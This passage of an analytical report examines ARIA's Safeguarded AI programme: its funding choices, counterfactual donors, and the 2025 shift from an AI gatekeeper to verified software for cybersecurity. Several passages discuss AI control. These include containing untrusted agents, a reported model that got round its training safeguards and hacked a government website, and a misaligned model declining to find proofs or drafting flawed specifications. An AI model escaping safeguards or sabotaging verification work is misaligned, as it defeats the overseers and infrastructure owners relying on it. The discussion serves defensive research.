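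The count shows that Dalrymple didn't use the theory call to pay his friends from the forums. It is weaker evidence that he judged independently of them, because he had asked for formal semantics, and most people who can write it are in computer science departments. Almost any director who issued that call would have ended up with a similar list. The theory projects also account for only £3.5 million, about 6% of the programme's budget.

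The projects on the list also share people and methods. Abate, Giacobbe, Capucci and Owen Lynch each appear on two projects, with Lynch a researcher on both Staton's team and Myers's. Capucci's project builds on the systems theory that Myers is developing. About half the projects use category theory or its diagrams. If category theory turns out to be a poor language for engineers' models, many of these projects will be less useful to the programme, even if their leads have little to do with LessWrong.

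Dalrymple looked beyond mathematicians in another call, which sought economists, lawyers and social and political scientists to work on how representative institutions could govern the technology. They could criticise how a gatekeeper might be used, but ARIA had already decided to build one.

### Two other public schemes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) divided the roles differently. In 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of about $20 million for research on systems that learn from data and must meet high safety standards. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures paid for part of it. NSF chose the projects through its usual merit review, in which outside experts assess proposals and NSF staff decide which to fund.

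NSF's reviewers don't have a veto either, so the difference from ARIA is smaller than the phrase "peer review" suggests. The two differ in who receives the advice, since an NSF programme officer looks after a field and usually has no personal plan to defend in it. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had academic judges and got some of its money from the community, whereas ARIA used public money and a judge from the community.

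The Alignment Project has public, corporate and philanthropic backers, and its advisers come from AI safety groups and universities. No single director has to believe in a project for it to get money, but a proposal that looks odd to everyone may have nobody to argue for it. ARIA, one of the backers, signed a collaboration agreement with UK AISI in July 2025, so some of its support for alignment now goes through judges it didn't appoint.

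A field with all three kinds of scheme is better protected against bad judgement than a field with only one. ARIA's model is the most likely to fund a strange plan on a large scale, which is useful if other schemes are too cautious, but it is also the least likely to stop such a plan if it is wrong.

### Whose judgement was it?

The theory awards are the best evidence that one director's taste replaced the community's judgement. Dalrymple could choose people without having to persuade a panel, and he chose ones that alignment donors had mostly not supported. He also had the authority to ask 22 teams for parts of a single design, which a fund that makes small grants to independent applicants would struggle to do.

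But he was free to choose the teams only because ARIA had already accepted his view of the problem, including the premises about danger that he shared with the community. The executives could have refused, and they may well have questioned him closely, but ARIA has published no sceptic's assessment of whether the danger was near enough, or the gatekeeper feasible enough, to justify spending £59 million.

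ARIA therefore accepted the community's view of which problem matters and relied on one director's taste to decide how to tackle it. This gives some protection against the community's mistakes about methods. If the community was wrong about the danger itself, ARIA's procedure was unlikely to reveal it, because reviewers were asked to assess proposals for a programme already based on the danger being real.

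Fisher is the first person with authority over the programme who both knows verification deeply and made her career outside the alignment community. She arrived too late to judge the original plan, but she was in post when Ammann published the revised thesis, and ARIA's rules give her the final say on new projects. Having run HACMS, she should know better than almost anyone how much work a proof takes and where it stops being useful. She also built her reputation by showing that formal methods can work, so anyone who doubts that these methods can make AI safe must still rely on outside reviewers, who cannot reject a project.

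## Would someone else have funded this work?

ARIA's leaders could accept the alignment community's view of the danger and still fund work that the community's donors would not. ARIA expects every programme to support work that would otherwise go undone. In *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024), ARIA also promised separate seed grants in the same field for researchers whose ambitions were "unlikely to be funded elsewhere".

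We can't observe what other donors would have done if ARIA had chosen a different programme in 2024, but we can see what they had already funded, how much money they had to spare, and what they have funded since.

### Grants before 2024

The most likely alternatives were four funders connected to the alignment community. Open Philanthropy was the largest. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies and funds research on them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gathers grant recommendations for FLI and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes mostly small grants, many to individuals.

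The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) grants for 2023 come to about $42 million. The grants in its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) add up to about $20.7 million for the first half of the year, and SFF (2023) expected to distribute $21.29 million for the second. None of these grants has "formal", "verification" or "proof" in its name or stated purpose, so any count of relevant grants depends on what the recipients do. The table includes recipients who worked on formal models, specifications or proofs, or on learning theory with credal sets. The details of Kosoy's funding come from *April 2023*, a report on the LTFF's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

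| Recipient | Link to the plan | Who paid, and when | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Credal sets | LTFF, late 2020 | about $100,000 |
| Kosoy | Credal sets | LTFF, 2022 or early 2023 | $100,000 |
| Kosoy | Credal sets | MIRI, matching the grant above | about $100,000 |
| Topos Institute | Category theory and modelling tools | SFF, first half of 2023 | $69,000 |
| Basis Research Institute | Probabilistic modelling | SFF, first half of 2023 | $126,000 |
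| ALTER | Home of Kosoy's team | Tallinn, second half of 2023 | $339,900 |
| Topos Institute | Category theory and modelling tools | Tallinn, second half of 2023 | $70,000 |
| Tegmark's group at MIT | Proofs about AI systems | Tallinn, second half of 2023 | $1,000,000 |

The total is about $1.9 million, or £1.5 million at $1.25 to the pound. More than half of it is Tallinn's grant to Tegmark's group. The table includes that group because Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that the only way to be sure of controlling very capable AI is to build it to provably meet human requirements. But Tallinn gave the money as general support, so the group could spend it on other research. Without that grant, the total is about $0.9 million.

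The count could be too high or too low. ALTER, Topos and Basis also received general support, so some of their money probably went to unrelated work. The count may also miss relevant grants. 52 recipients of LTFF grants worth $1.41 million asked the fund not to publish any details, and many of Tallinn's other grants in late 2023 are listed under a surname and a broad phrase such as "Alignment Research".

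The table omits Open Philanthropy because its traceable contributions were indirect. None of its eight listed grants to FHI, where Dalrymple worked, was explicitly for formal guarantees. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, and it also paid for part of the National Science Foundation's $20 million programme on safe learning systems, which overlaps with work on certified controllers. Adding that programme, or any grants to university verification groups, would raise the total considerably.

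### Whether the donors could have afforded it

ARIA's £59 million, spread over the three and a half years from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, comes to about £17 million ($21 million) a year. SFF and its partners distributed roughly that much in the second half of 2023, on everything from biosecurity to election reform. ARIA's annual figure is also about 13 times the table's figure for 2023. The LTFF would have needed eight years, at its 2022 and early 2023 rate, to spend as much as ARIA's programme.

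Besides these funds, a total for technical AI safety would have to include what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams, which they rarely publish. The nearest public comparison is the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 with over £15 million and which has since grown to £27 million. Its backers will also spend that sum over several years, so ARIA's £59 million is a better comparison than the yearly figure.

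ARIA's sum is what it has committed, though, not what it has awarded or spent. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that tooling was fully funded but that some of the money for applications was still unallocated. The two award figures given earlier, £22 million for eight security projects and £3.5 million for the theory call, add up to 43% of the commitment, not counting tooling awards. On its programme page, ARIA warns applicants to the rolling call that it may make no awards in some cycles. Teams have until the end of 2027 to do the work, so ARIA probably spent well under £17 million in the first year and will spend more near the end.

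The philanthropic figures also mix recommended grants with actual payments. SFF publishes recommendations, a few of which may never be paid. The LTFF recommended $13 million between January 2022 and April 2023 and paid out $12.16 million.

The LTFF had little money to spare when Dalrymple was writing his thesis. It had raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available for the kind of projects it funds. By July 2023 it had under $1 million in reserve and had put on hold about 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made. It accepted 37% of applications in the period to April 2023, but only 19% in the following 11 months, when it paid out $5.4 million (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, *May 2023 to March 2024*, 2024).

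The four funders were also not fully independent. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka et al., 2021) reports that the LTFF received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF that year. SFF recommended another $564,000 for it in late 2023, and Open Philanthropy supplied nearly half of the LTFF's other funding. An applicant who approached all four would therefore largely have been asking for money from Tallinn, Good Ventures and FLI, so a refusal from one funder was some evidence that the others would refuse too.

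Of the four, only Open Philanthropy had clearly made a single grant on anything like this scale, when it gave FHI $12.3 million for work on global catastrophic risks. So whether anyone else in the community would have funded the whole programme depends mostly on whether Open Philanthropy would have.

### "Very little R&D effort"

Dalrymple justified the programme partly by claiming that "very little R&D effort" was going into quantitative guarantees about how deployed AI would behave, "even compared to AI safety as a whole". SFF's grants support that claim. The recipients in the table received about 4% of SFF's 2023 grant money, or 1.4% without Tegmark's group, and those grants also covered other work.

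The claim is much weaker if it includes verification research that nobody had labelled AI safety. Dalrymple's references show that academics had worked for years on the plan's components. Unlike the thesis, ARIA's paper on the wider field also cites *Toward verified artificial intelligence*, the programme Seshia and colleagues had proposed, as well as two projects on language models for mathematics. But hardly anyone had funded the attempt to combine these components into a safeguard for very capable AI.

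Dalrymple blamed widespread doubts about whether such guarantees were practical, but the donors may also have had few proposals to consider. Omohundro was one of SFF's six advisers in the first half of 2023, a few months before he and Tegmark published their paper. SFF says its method generally favours grants that at least one adviser is excited about, rather than grants that excite every adviser. An ambitious proposal for provably safe AI would therefore have had a likely supporter in Omohundro, yet the closest grants in that round were the modest ones to Topos and Basis.

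This is only suggestive, because SFF doesn't publish its applicants or say how Omohundro scored them. But it is consistent with the fact that no team was building the Open Agency Architecture in 2023. If people were scarcer than money, even an open-minded donor who waited for applications would have found little to fund. ARIA hired someone to write a plan and then advertised for people to carry out its parts, which is a better way to start a field that has no applicants.

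The community's donors also sometimes funded work they found obscure. Oliver Habryka, who assessed Kosoy's grant for the LTFF, wrote that he had engaged relatively little with her central research agenda and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him straightforwardly. He approved the grant anyway, relying on good references and her contributions to other discussions. In the same report, he called a series of grants to another researcher among the fund's best in recent years, though he strongly disagreed with the direction of most of that researcher's work.

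So an unfashionable theorist could get about $50,000 a year from each of two donors. Habryka could take a chance on a stipend based on references, but anyone asked for $74 million would want to know whether the parts of the plan fitted together.

### People who already had an income

Private money paid for the plan before ARIA did. Dalrymple's CV shows that he held his fellowship at FHI from 2021 to 2023 while working half-time for Protocol Labs, the company behind the Filecoin data-storage network. He went to FHI to study metaethics, hoping to align AI with moral truth "in case that exists". He was free to change topic, so he turned to what became the Open Agency Architecture without needing anyone to approve a grant for work on formal guarantees.

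Dalrymple could not have stayed at FHI for long, since it closed in April 2024, but he might have found another patron. Google co-founder Larry Page gave him a personal grant in 2010–11, as did the investor Peter Thiel in 2012–13, when Dalrymple was trying to simulate a worm's nervous system. Those grants suggest that someone would have paid him to keep thinking about his plan, but not that anyone would have paid for 22 theory teams and several software companies to work on it.

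Kosoy's project is the clearest example of work that probably didn't depend on ARIA. Three private sources had supported her team's work before the theory call, and her research agenda was older than the programme. The team still seeks donations from the public for the same line of research through a fundraising page, *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, with Kosoy as adviser and Appel as one of two employees.

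Tallinn's support for ALTER fell after ARIA arrived, from $339,900 in late 2023 to $60,000 plus $22,000 in matching funds in SFF's 2025 round, according to Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund Recommendations*. The drop is consistent with public money replacing private money but doesn't prove it, since ALTER also does other work, it may have asked for less, and different advisers may have judged it differently.

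If ARIA did replace some of this money, there was still a benefit. A donor who no longer had to support Kosoy could support someone else, and the LTFF was turning away four out of five applicants. But that benefit has little to do with formal guarantees.

For the academic teams, the question is what they would have worked on without ARIA, since most of them had university posts and their subjects already attracted public money. Topos Institute's *Supporters* lists the US Air Force's research office, DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and the oil company Chevron alongside ARIA, SFF and Tallinn. A category theorist with a good idea about modelling complex systems could therefore look for funding outside programmes on safe AI.

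Some of ARIA's theory money therefore probably paid for papers that the same people would have written anyway. Session types and neural certificates, for example, are older than the programme. But the ARIA projects on them are partly new work, because they extend the existing methods towards something the programme needed.

The terms of ARIA's funding were more unusual than the subjects it funded. Dalrymple expected theory teams to review their direction every few months, or even monthly, and to switch problems if that made sense. He planned to judge them largely by how much they built on each other's results. A normal research grant ties academics to their original proposal and rewards papers whether or not another team uses them. So the attempt to get separate researchers to produce one usable language was the part of the theory work that most depended on ARIA, and its value depends on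 whether they succeed.

The best way to measure how much difference ARIA made would be to see what its unsuccessful applicants did next, but ARIA doesn't publish their names. If most of them found other money and did the research they had proposed, ARIA's grants made little difference to the winners too. ARIA also planned to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare bids for the cancelled machine-learning award. It would be similarly informative to know whether any of those teams has since found another backer.

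### Later money for similar goals

Atlas Computing's funding is the clearest example of private money that followed ARIA's decision. The non-profit, formed in October 2023, set out to build prototypes and a wider network around Dalrymple's programme and soon raised nearly $1 million, mostly from SFF and Protocol Labs. Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing — Research Exploration* records another $100,000, which Open Philanthropy recommended for Atlas to explore technical safety topics and develop proposals.

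In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2024) told supporters in February that Atlas had mostly been raising money, planning and making contacts, and was popularising "provable safety properties". Miyazono reported that by July, Atlas and a researcher at the Topos Institute had produced a report on AI tools that could help formal-methods specialists do far more. Atlas then hired Topos to build some of these tools. Miyazono (2025) wrote in a later update that by November 2025 Atlas had moved on to a broader strategy of helping specialists start new organisations to deal with neglected AI problems.

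This was a real response to ARIA, but it was small and involved a fairly close-knit group. The $1.1 million raised was about 1.5% of ARIA's commitment. Protocol Labs had employed Dalrymple, SFF had funded others with similar ideas, and Topos received money from both Atlas and ARIA.

The same donors did more for a related idea. In the second half of 2024, Tallinn, FLI and the investor Blake Borgeson devoted a funding round to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms built into computing hardware that let rival parties verify that everyone is keeping to agreed rules. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) invited projects that would test whether such mechanisms are feasible, and Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* confirms that FLI took part. Dalrymple and Ammann later co-wrote a paper on the subject.

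That round is the best evidence that private donors would have backed an idea like Dalrymple's. They chose one speculative technical proposal and asked people to work on it, much as ARIA does. They might have done the same for gatekeepers if ARIA hadn't funded that work first. But they held the round after ARIA had announced its programme, and seeing a government take guarantees seriously may have encouraged them.

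Other schemes now cover parts of the original plan. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* supports formal verification among other security technologies. The Alignment Project lists learning theory among its research areas, and AISI's *Learning Theory* covers how training determines what a model does in unfamiliar situations. A theorist with interests like Kosoy's could apply to the Alignment Project today, which was not possible when ARIA opened its theory call in 2024.

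LawZero launched in 2025 with nearly $30 million, far more than Atlas raised. Backers were therefore willing to fund a big, unorthodox safety laboratory if the right person led it. Bengio may not have needed ARIA's example, since his reputation and his interest in quantitative guarantees both predate the programme. Dalrymple has no doctorate, and even sympathetic readers called his plan crazy, so he would have found it harder to raise as much.

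AI that finds proofs has attracted the most capable backers. Ammann's reading list includes a 2025 *Nature* paper on a Google DeepMind system that reasons formally at the level of the mathematical Olympiad, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released the same year. Companies have their own reasons to build such systems, since a proof checker gives a model a perfectly reliable signal to train on. Dalrymple wanted at least one partner organisation to share the cost of the machine-learning work. This would have been a sensible use of public money unless the partner would have done the work anyway, in which case ARIA would have been subsidising it.

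### Money drawn in and money replaced

By a rough calculation, alignment donors would have spent about £4.5 million, or 8% of ARIA's commitment, if they had kept paying at the 2023 rate for three and a half years. This assumes that all the money in the table went to formal guarantees. Tripling the rate would have covered 23%, and they would have had to raise it 13-fold to match ARIA.

Such an increase is conceivable, because interest in AI safety grew quickly after 2023 and Good Ventures could have afforded it. But donors would have needed a reason to favour this approach over many others that were also short of money. Kosoy's stipends and the grants to Topos suggest that donors saw it as one of dozens of long shots worth funding.

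The calculation leaves out companies, defence agencies and research councils. These funders were already paying for better proof-finding AI and for verified software, as in HACMS, so ARIA's contribution there is mostly to speed up the work or choose different targets. They had much less reason to pay for a language in which engineers, epidemiologists and AI systems could write compatible world-models, or for social scientists to study who should set the limits on risk. No company would profit much from either, and neither fits neatly into an academic discipline.

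ARIA seems to have attracted little new money so far, at least for formal guarantees. Atlas's $1.1 million is the only sum clearly connected to the programme. The hardware round and LawZero involve some of the same people, but their backers had other reasons to fund them. ARIA's support for the Alignment Project doesn't count because it is ARIA's own money.

ARIA's money probably didn't replace much private money either, because there was little to replace. It overlaps more with research that universities and companies would have done for other purposes, but nobody can reliably estimate how much. If half of ARIA's money paid for such research, the remaining £29.5 million would still be about 20 times the philanthropic total in the table.

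Even without ARIA, someone would probably have tried to use AI systems to make safety guarantees once those systems could find difficult proofs. In that case, ARIA's funding let the work start earlier, perhaps by two or three years, and created a group of researchers who already knew the problem. If AI was advancing as fast as Dalrymple believed, starting this work in 2024 was worth far more than starting it in 2027.

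## How did the change of direction in 2025 alter the bet?

Rapid progress in AI strengthened the case for starting this work in 2024. By November 2025, Dalrymple thought AI was advancing so fast that the programme should stop trying to develop its own safeguarded AI. ARIA moved the money into tools for proving properties of software, and later chose computer security as their first use. This change makes a useful result more likely, but verified software protects people from advanced AI differently from a gatekeeper, and many more organisations want to pay for it.

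### How ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area

The machine-learning award was worth £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, and applications were about to close. According to Dalrymple's interview with ARIA, he told Ammann and Rowstron, the chief technology officer, that he would probably not pick any of the applicants. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" That option hadn't occurred to Dalrymple, but he quickly agreed. They called Gur, then the chief executive, who approved at once.

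Few research directors would give up the central part of their own plan so readily, and a conventional research council could hardly have moved so fast. Rowstron, who made the suggestion, had joined after the launch and so had less invested in the original design. But all four people in Dalrymple's account worked for ARIA, and he didn't mention consulting anyone outside it.

Dalrymple's main reason was that every new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. METR, a non-profit that measures AI progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete, had found the same with four or five models in a row. He concluded that a dedicated team would spend £18 million on abilities that AI companies were about to develop anyway.

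He explained the decision entirely by what the models could do, and didn't say whether he had come to think they were easier to align. That affects the bet, because a gatekeeper is less necessary if frontier models are turning out to be cooperative, but more necessary than before, and harder to build in time, if they are only turning out to be capable. Ammann leaves the question open in the revised thesis, where she asks "whether we should assume frontier models remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

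### Why a gatekeeper looked less useful

Ammann adds a political reason. The programme was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, but she now thinks a timely international agreement on this is less likely. In Dalrymple's stag hunt, a player who expects its rival to race should race too, even if the gatekeeper works perfectly.

ARIA gave another reason for dropping the second round of grid and supply-chain applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chatbot. A criminal has no reason to go through a gatekeeper if he can already use a powerful model directly, so the plan assumed that companies might not release AI with dangerous uses to the public. According to ARIA's programme page, the pace of progress had falsified that hypothesis.

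These reasons to doubt that anyone would adopt the gatekeeper would apply even if the mathematics had succeeded, and they also apply to most other plans that require developers to hold back. Rival developers and states would have had to accept the gatekeeper. ARIA therefore replaced it with a safeguard that the owner of a single piece of software can adopt alone.

| | Original plan | Revised plan |
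|---|---|---|
| Who develops the AI | One non-profit with strict security | Mainly the frontier companies |
| What the first proofs would cover | A controller's effects on the world | The behaviour of a software component |
| How this would reduce the danger from AI | Developers deploy powerful AI only behind safeguards | Attackers, human or AI, find fewer ways in |
| Who has to cooperate | Rival developers and states | The software's owners |

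Ammann also took over the programme from Dalrymple. ARIA says that he chose to become technical adviser and that the existing tooling contracts, budgets and objectives did not change with the handover. Ammann had taken part in the conversation that ended the machine-learning area, so her appointment confirmed the new direction rather than causing it.

### The revised thesis

Ammann starts from the observation that AI can now write software much faster than anyone can check it. She cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists that would have taken human engineers two to 17 weeks. People lose most of that speed if they have to read every line, but otherwise they have to trust the model.

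Her answer is an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents work together to write software and prove things about it. (Technical areas are numbered here as in 2026.) TA1 Tooling has four parts, and the example of a firewall protecting a water plant shows what each would do.

The theory teams are to define a common language for models. The firewall is a program that moves in distinct steps, the pumps behind it change continuously, and faults occur at random. Engineers usually describe these in different mathematical languages, and Ammann wants one underlying language that can express and combine them all. The language should handle any set of possible states that is σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it. Ordinary three-dimensional space is σ-compact, for example, because balls of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on cover it. Ammann's precedent for a common language is Edgar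 Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis of most modern databases.

The infrastructure teams are to build a database that checks a proof before it saves a change. Suppose the database contains the rule that no unsigned message may reach the pumps. An agent that rewrites the firewall's message reader can save its work only with a proof that the rule still holds. Hundreds of agents can then work in parallel on their own copies, and when two changes conflict, the database identifies the rule they break instead of just the lines of text that differ. Anything stored as a theorem is true if the proof checker and its axioms are sound.

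People would no longer need to check the proofs, so their main job would be to check the rules and assumptions. The teams working on human review are to help by bringing up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For instance, the tool might prompt the plant's engineers to decide what should happen if a signed message arrives twice. The last part of TA1 concerns institutions. A regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the firewall the plant actually runs, and the manufacturer may want to provide that assurance without revealing its code.

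Much of the original design survives. Ammann still wants to express limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. She still lists electricity grids and neural controllers with a monitor and a backup as possible uses, but she no longer makes success depend on them. She is considering another call for applications in 2027, which would leave new teams at most a year before the programme ends.

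The policy on secrecy has changed more. In 2024 Dalrymple expected the machine-learning team to keep most of its inventions secret to prevent misuse. By late 2025 he wanted frontier companies to train their models on the programme's tools and examples, since a model can't cheat a proof checker as easily as it can a set of tests. He called this a win-win, because models trained on the tools would be better at using them. ARIA would also be helping to make frontier models more capable. The effect is probably small, because the companies have plenty of other training material for formal reasoning, but it is an odd result for a programme that began out of concern about the danger of those models.

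### HACMS and the price of a proof

ARIA's best evidence that verified software can resist attack comes from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann recounts that HACMS researchers built formally verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and that expert attackers could not break it.

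One of the verified components was seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can read, change and run. An attacker who takes over a helicopter's camera software should not be able to reach the flight controls through it, because the kernel keeps the two apart. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the camera software, as long as nothing essential depends on it.

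HACMS is stronger evidence than most of the evidence for the original plan, because it tested proofs against determined attackers on real machines. But verifying the code was labour-intensive. The 9,300 lines of seL4 took about 27 person-years, or one person-year for every 340 lines or so. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. Ammann admits that formal methods are still a specialist tool, nine years after HACMS ended.

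The work continues after the first proof. Proofcraft (2026), a company that verifies seL4, announced in August that it had proved the kernel keeps programs' information confidential on AArch64, the 64-bit version of the ARM processor design. It had proved in 2024 that the kernel works as specified there, and in 2025 that programs can't tamper with each other. So it took more than two years to establish all three properties on one type of processor, for a kernel researchers had first verified in 2009.

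AI could change these costs. In a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, which ARIA's call for proposals cites, ordinary language models were given 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs with proofs that the programs met them. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, which are all languages for verified programming. Dafny leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually requires more of it to be written out. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so it tested only the writing of programs and proofs, which a checker can grade.

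Ammann's other example is zlib, a compression library that runs on almost every computer. The organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Most users care about this property more than any other. But an attacker would probably send a malformed file that no compressor produced, and the theorem doesn't cover such files. Somebody has to think of that case and write another specification for it.

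### Eight projects and a red team

ARIA opened its cybersecurity call in May 2026 with £20 million. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", each with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million, to build important software components and prove their security properties. A separate red team would try to break what they built.

The work runs in eight-week sprints. A blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks. A red team, which can watch the whole process, then attacks the component for a week and reports every attempt, with enough detail for others to repeat any that succeed. In the last week the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA. A project running from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027 would have time for eight sprints.

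ARIA backed eight projects with £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. They include the work on containing AI agents and on Android code. On the call's timetable, the red team would deliver its first reports in mid-October 2026, so the projects have had little time to produce results. Innovate UK Business Connect, a government-backed network for businesses, gives 31 October as the next deadline for the rolling call.

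ARIA's budget guidance shows how much the work relies on frontier AI. ARIA expects a team of two to four people to spend up to £200,000 on computing per sprint on average. Over eight sprints, computing could cost £1.6 million, more than half of an average grant. Some of this would presumably go to the companies whose models the teams use.

In the call, ARIA argues that defenders have a natural advantage in what it calls "pure cyber", where an attacker can only send data to a machine. If engineers can specify everything the software may do and prove that it does nothing else, the attacker has no flaws left to exploit. This avoids much of the difficulty of modelling the world, since a program's code already determines what it does. But engineers still have to model the hardware, and ARIA notes that manufacturers often describe a processor's behaviour only in hundreds of pages of prose, with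 ambiguities that show up when two processors do different things.

The choice of target matters because scattered proofs achieve little. Suppose a system has 20 components, each with a 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker in (the numbers are invented). The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 88%. If engineers prove ten of the components secure, the chance is still 65%, and they would have to prove 19 secure to reduce it to 10%. A verified barrier between the components, however, can stop a flaw in one from exposing the rest. This favours targets such as kernels, firewalls and containers for AI agents.

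The programme's new opportunity space, "Trust Everything, Everywhere", has little to do with alignment so far. It also contains a programme called Scaling Trust. Eleven small grants listed in ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* fund ways to verify physical things, such as markers inside a machine part that prove where it came from.

### If alignment fails

A proof that a firewall blocks unsigned messages holds whether the sender is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. Verified software could therefore protect people even if post-training, interpretability and every other alignment method failed. The gatekeeper was meant to work in the same circumstances, but only if AI developers agreed to use it, whereas a water company can install a firewall whatever those developers do.

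There is already some need for such protection. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that an OpenAI model got round its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. A verified container might have stopped the model, depending on how it got out. The project on containing AI agents is closer to the programme's original purpose than any other ARIA has described. It would limit what an untrusted AI can do to other computers, but not what the AI says to people.

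Verified software has almost no chance of success by the strict standard used earlier, that an agenda must be enough by itself. ARIA's definition of pure cyber excludes attacks that trick an employee, exploit a badly configured system or corrupt a supplier. An AI might still use such attacks, for example by persuading someone to switch off a firewall it can't break.

But protection that isn't enough by itself can still prevent some disasters. Suppose the other alignment agendas have a 64% chance of failing, and half of those failures would lead to disaster without better defences. Suppose also that 35% of those disasters would require a purely technical break-in, and that verified software would stop one in ten of these. Verified software would then reduce the chance of disaster by about 1.1 percentage points (64% × 50% × 35% × 10%). A gatekeeper with an independent 3% chance of complete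 success would reduce it by about 1 point (64% × 50% × 3%).

Only the 35% has any empirical basis. It is the middle of ARIA's estimate of how much of the present cost of cyberattacks comes from pure cyber, and a capable AI might well choose other methods. Still, by this calculation, ARIA may not have given up much protection by abandoning the more ambitious goal. That depends mainly on how widely people use the verified components. Eight projects alone could hardly stop one break-in in ten, so Ammann is right to say that the most important uses would have to come after the programme ends.

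### What still depends on aligned AI

ARIA writes in the call that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". In the revised thesis, Ammann writes that the benefit from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". These statements are compatible because they concern different parts of the work.

The proof checker would still reject a misaligned model's false proofs, but the model could refuse to look for real ones. It could also do harm where there is no proof to check, for instance by drafting a specification that omits the malformed file. Misalignment would therefore slow down the proofs and make the specifications less trustworthy. The helper models in the original plan had the same weakness. But a specification for a software component is much shorter than a model of a power grid and its users, so human reviewers are more likely to find the gap.

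The timing also helps, because a proof that a cooperative model finds in 2027 is still valid if its successors in 2030 are hostile. If Ammann is right to worry that models may not stay steerable, that is a reason to verify as much as possible while they are. This use of the models requires alignment to hold for only a few years, whereas a plan to let AI systems design their own successors requires it to hold at every step. The verified code would still need maintenance, which can be a lot of work, as the seL4 proofs show.

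So the revised programme is less exposed than most alignment work to a sudden failure of alignment in later models, but more exposed than the phrase "does not require trust" suggests. It also does nothing to make those models safe, which would still be necessary even if verified software withstood their attacks.

### Judges, origin and money after the change

The most important new judge is the red team, an independent organisation paid to find failures every eight weeks. ARIA doesn't allow the same organisation to both build and red-team. Under the original procedure, outside experts assessed proposals but couldn't show that the plan was wrong. The red team can show that a component is insecure, but not that ARIA should have spent the money on something else.

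The people who run the programme are less independent of its past. Ammann says she has worked for nearly a decade on "making transformative AI go well". Martinez Suñe, who defended guaranteed safe AI against Dickson, is now the programme's science and technology lead and helps run an AI safety fellowship. Fisher has a different background, but her own earlier programme is ARIA's main precedent.

The idea behind the new work owes much less to the alignment forums than the original plan did. DARPA and university researchers had developed and tested verified systems software long before ARIA took it up, although Dalrymple's early roadmap for the forums also included it. The rationalist and effective-altruist community mainly contributed a sense of urgency about AI, which governments and security companies shared by 2026.

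For the same reason, others are now more likely to fund the work. *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article by Metz, reports that start-ups such as &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to verify the world's software with Lean. One of &Truth's founders is Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor whose work on certificates ARIA cites in its call. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported Proofcraft's work on seL4.

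ARIA's money probably still makes more difference to the common modelling language and the tools for human review than to the search for proofs, where these companies are strongest. Among the security projects, it could make the most difference for old equipment in water plants and power stations, whose owners are unlikely to be a start-up's first customers. A project on Android code seems more likely to happen without ARIA, since Google has an obvious interest in it.

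### Acting on the same trend as everyone else

Dalrymple changed course because of METR's measurements. In the revised thesis, Ammann supports the decision with METR's updated figures and an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Many others use the same or very similar evidence. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models did even better than that.

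On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Two days later, the British government announced about £600 million of spending, mostly on defence against AI threats to health and security. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* lists £130 million for cyber defence, about six times what ARIA is spending on its eight projects. ARIA's turn to cybersecurity looked prescient within a year, but others had also judged cyber defence to be important.

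ARIA's agreement with the government about the problem isn't a fault in itself, because a funder who ignored good evidence in order to be different would be wasting money. ARIA is also testing a different solution. The government's plans include AI tools for finding vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Ammann considers that necessary but calls it a cat-and-mouse game, because attackers can use the same tools and don't have to wait, as defenders do, for a convenient time to install a patch.

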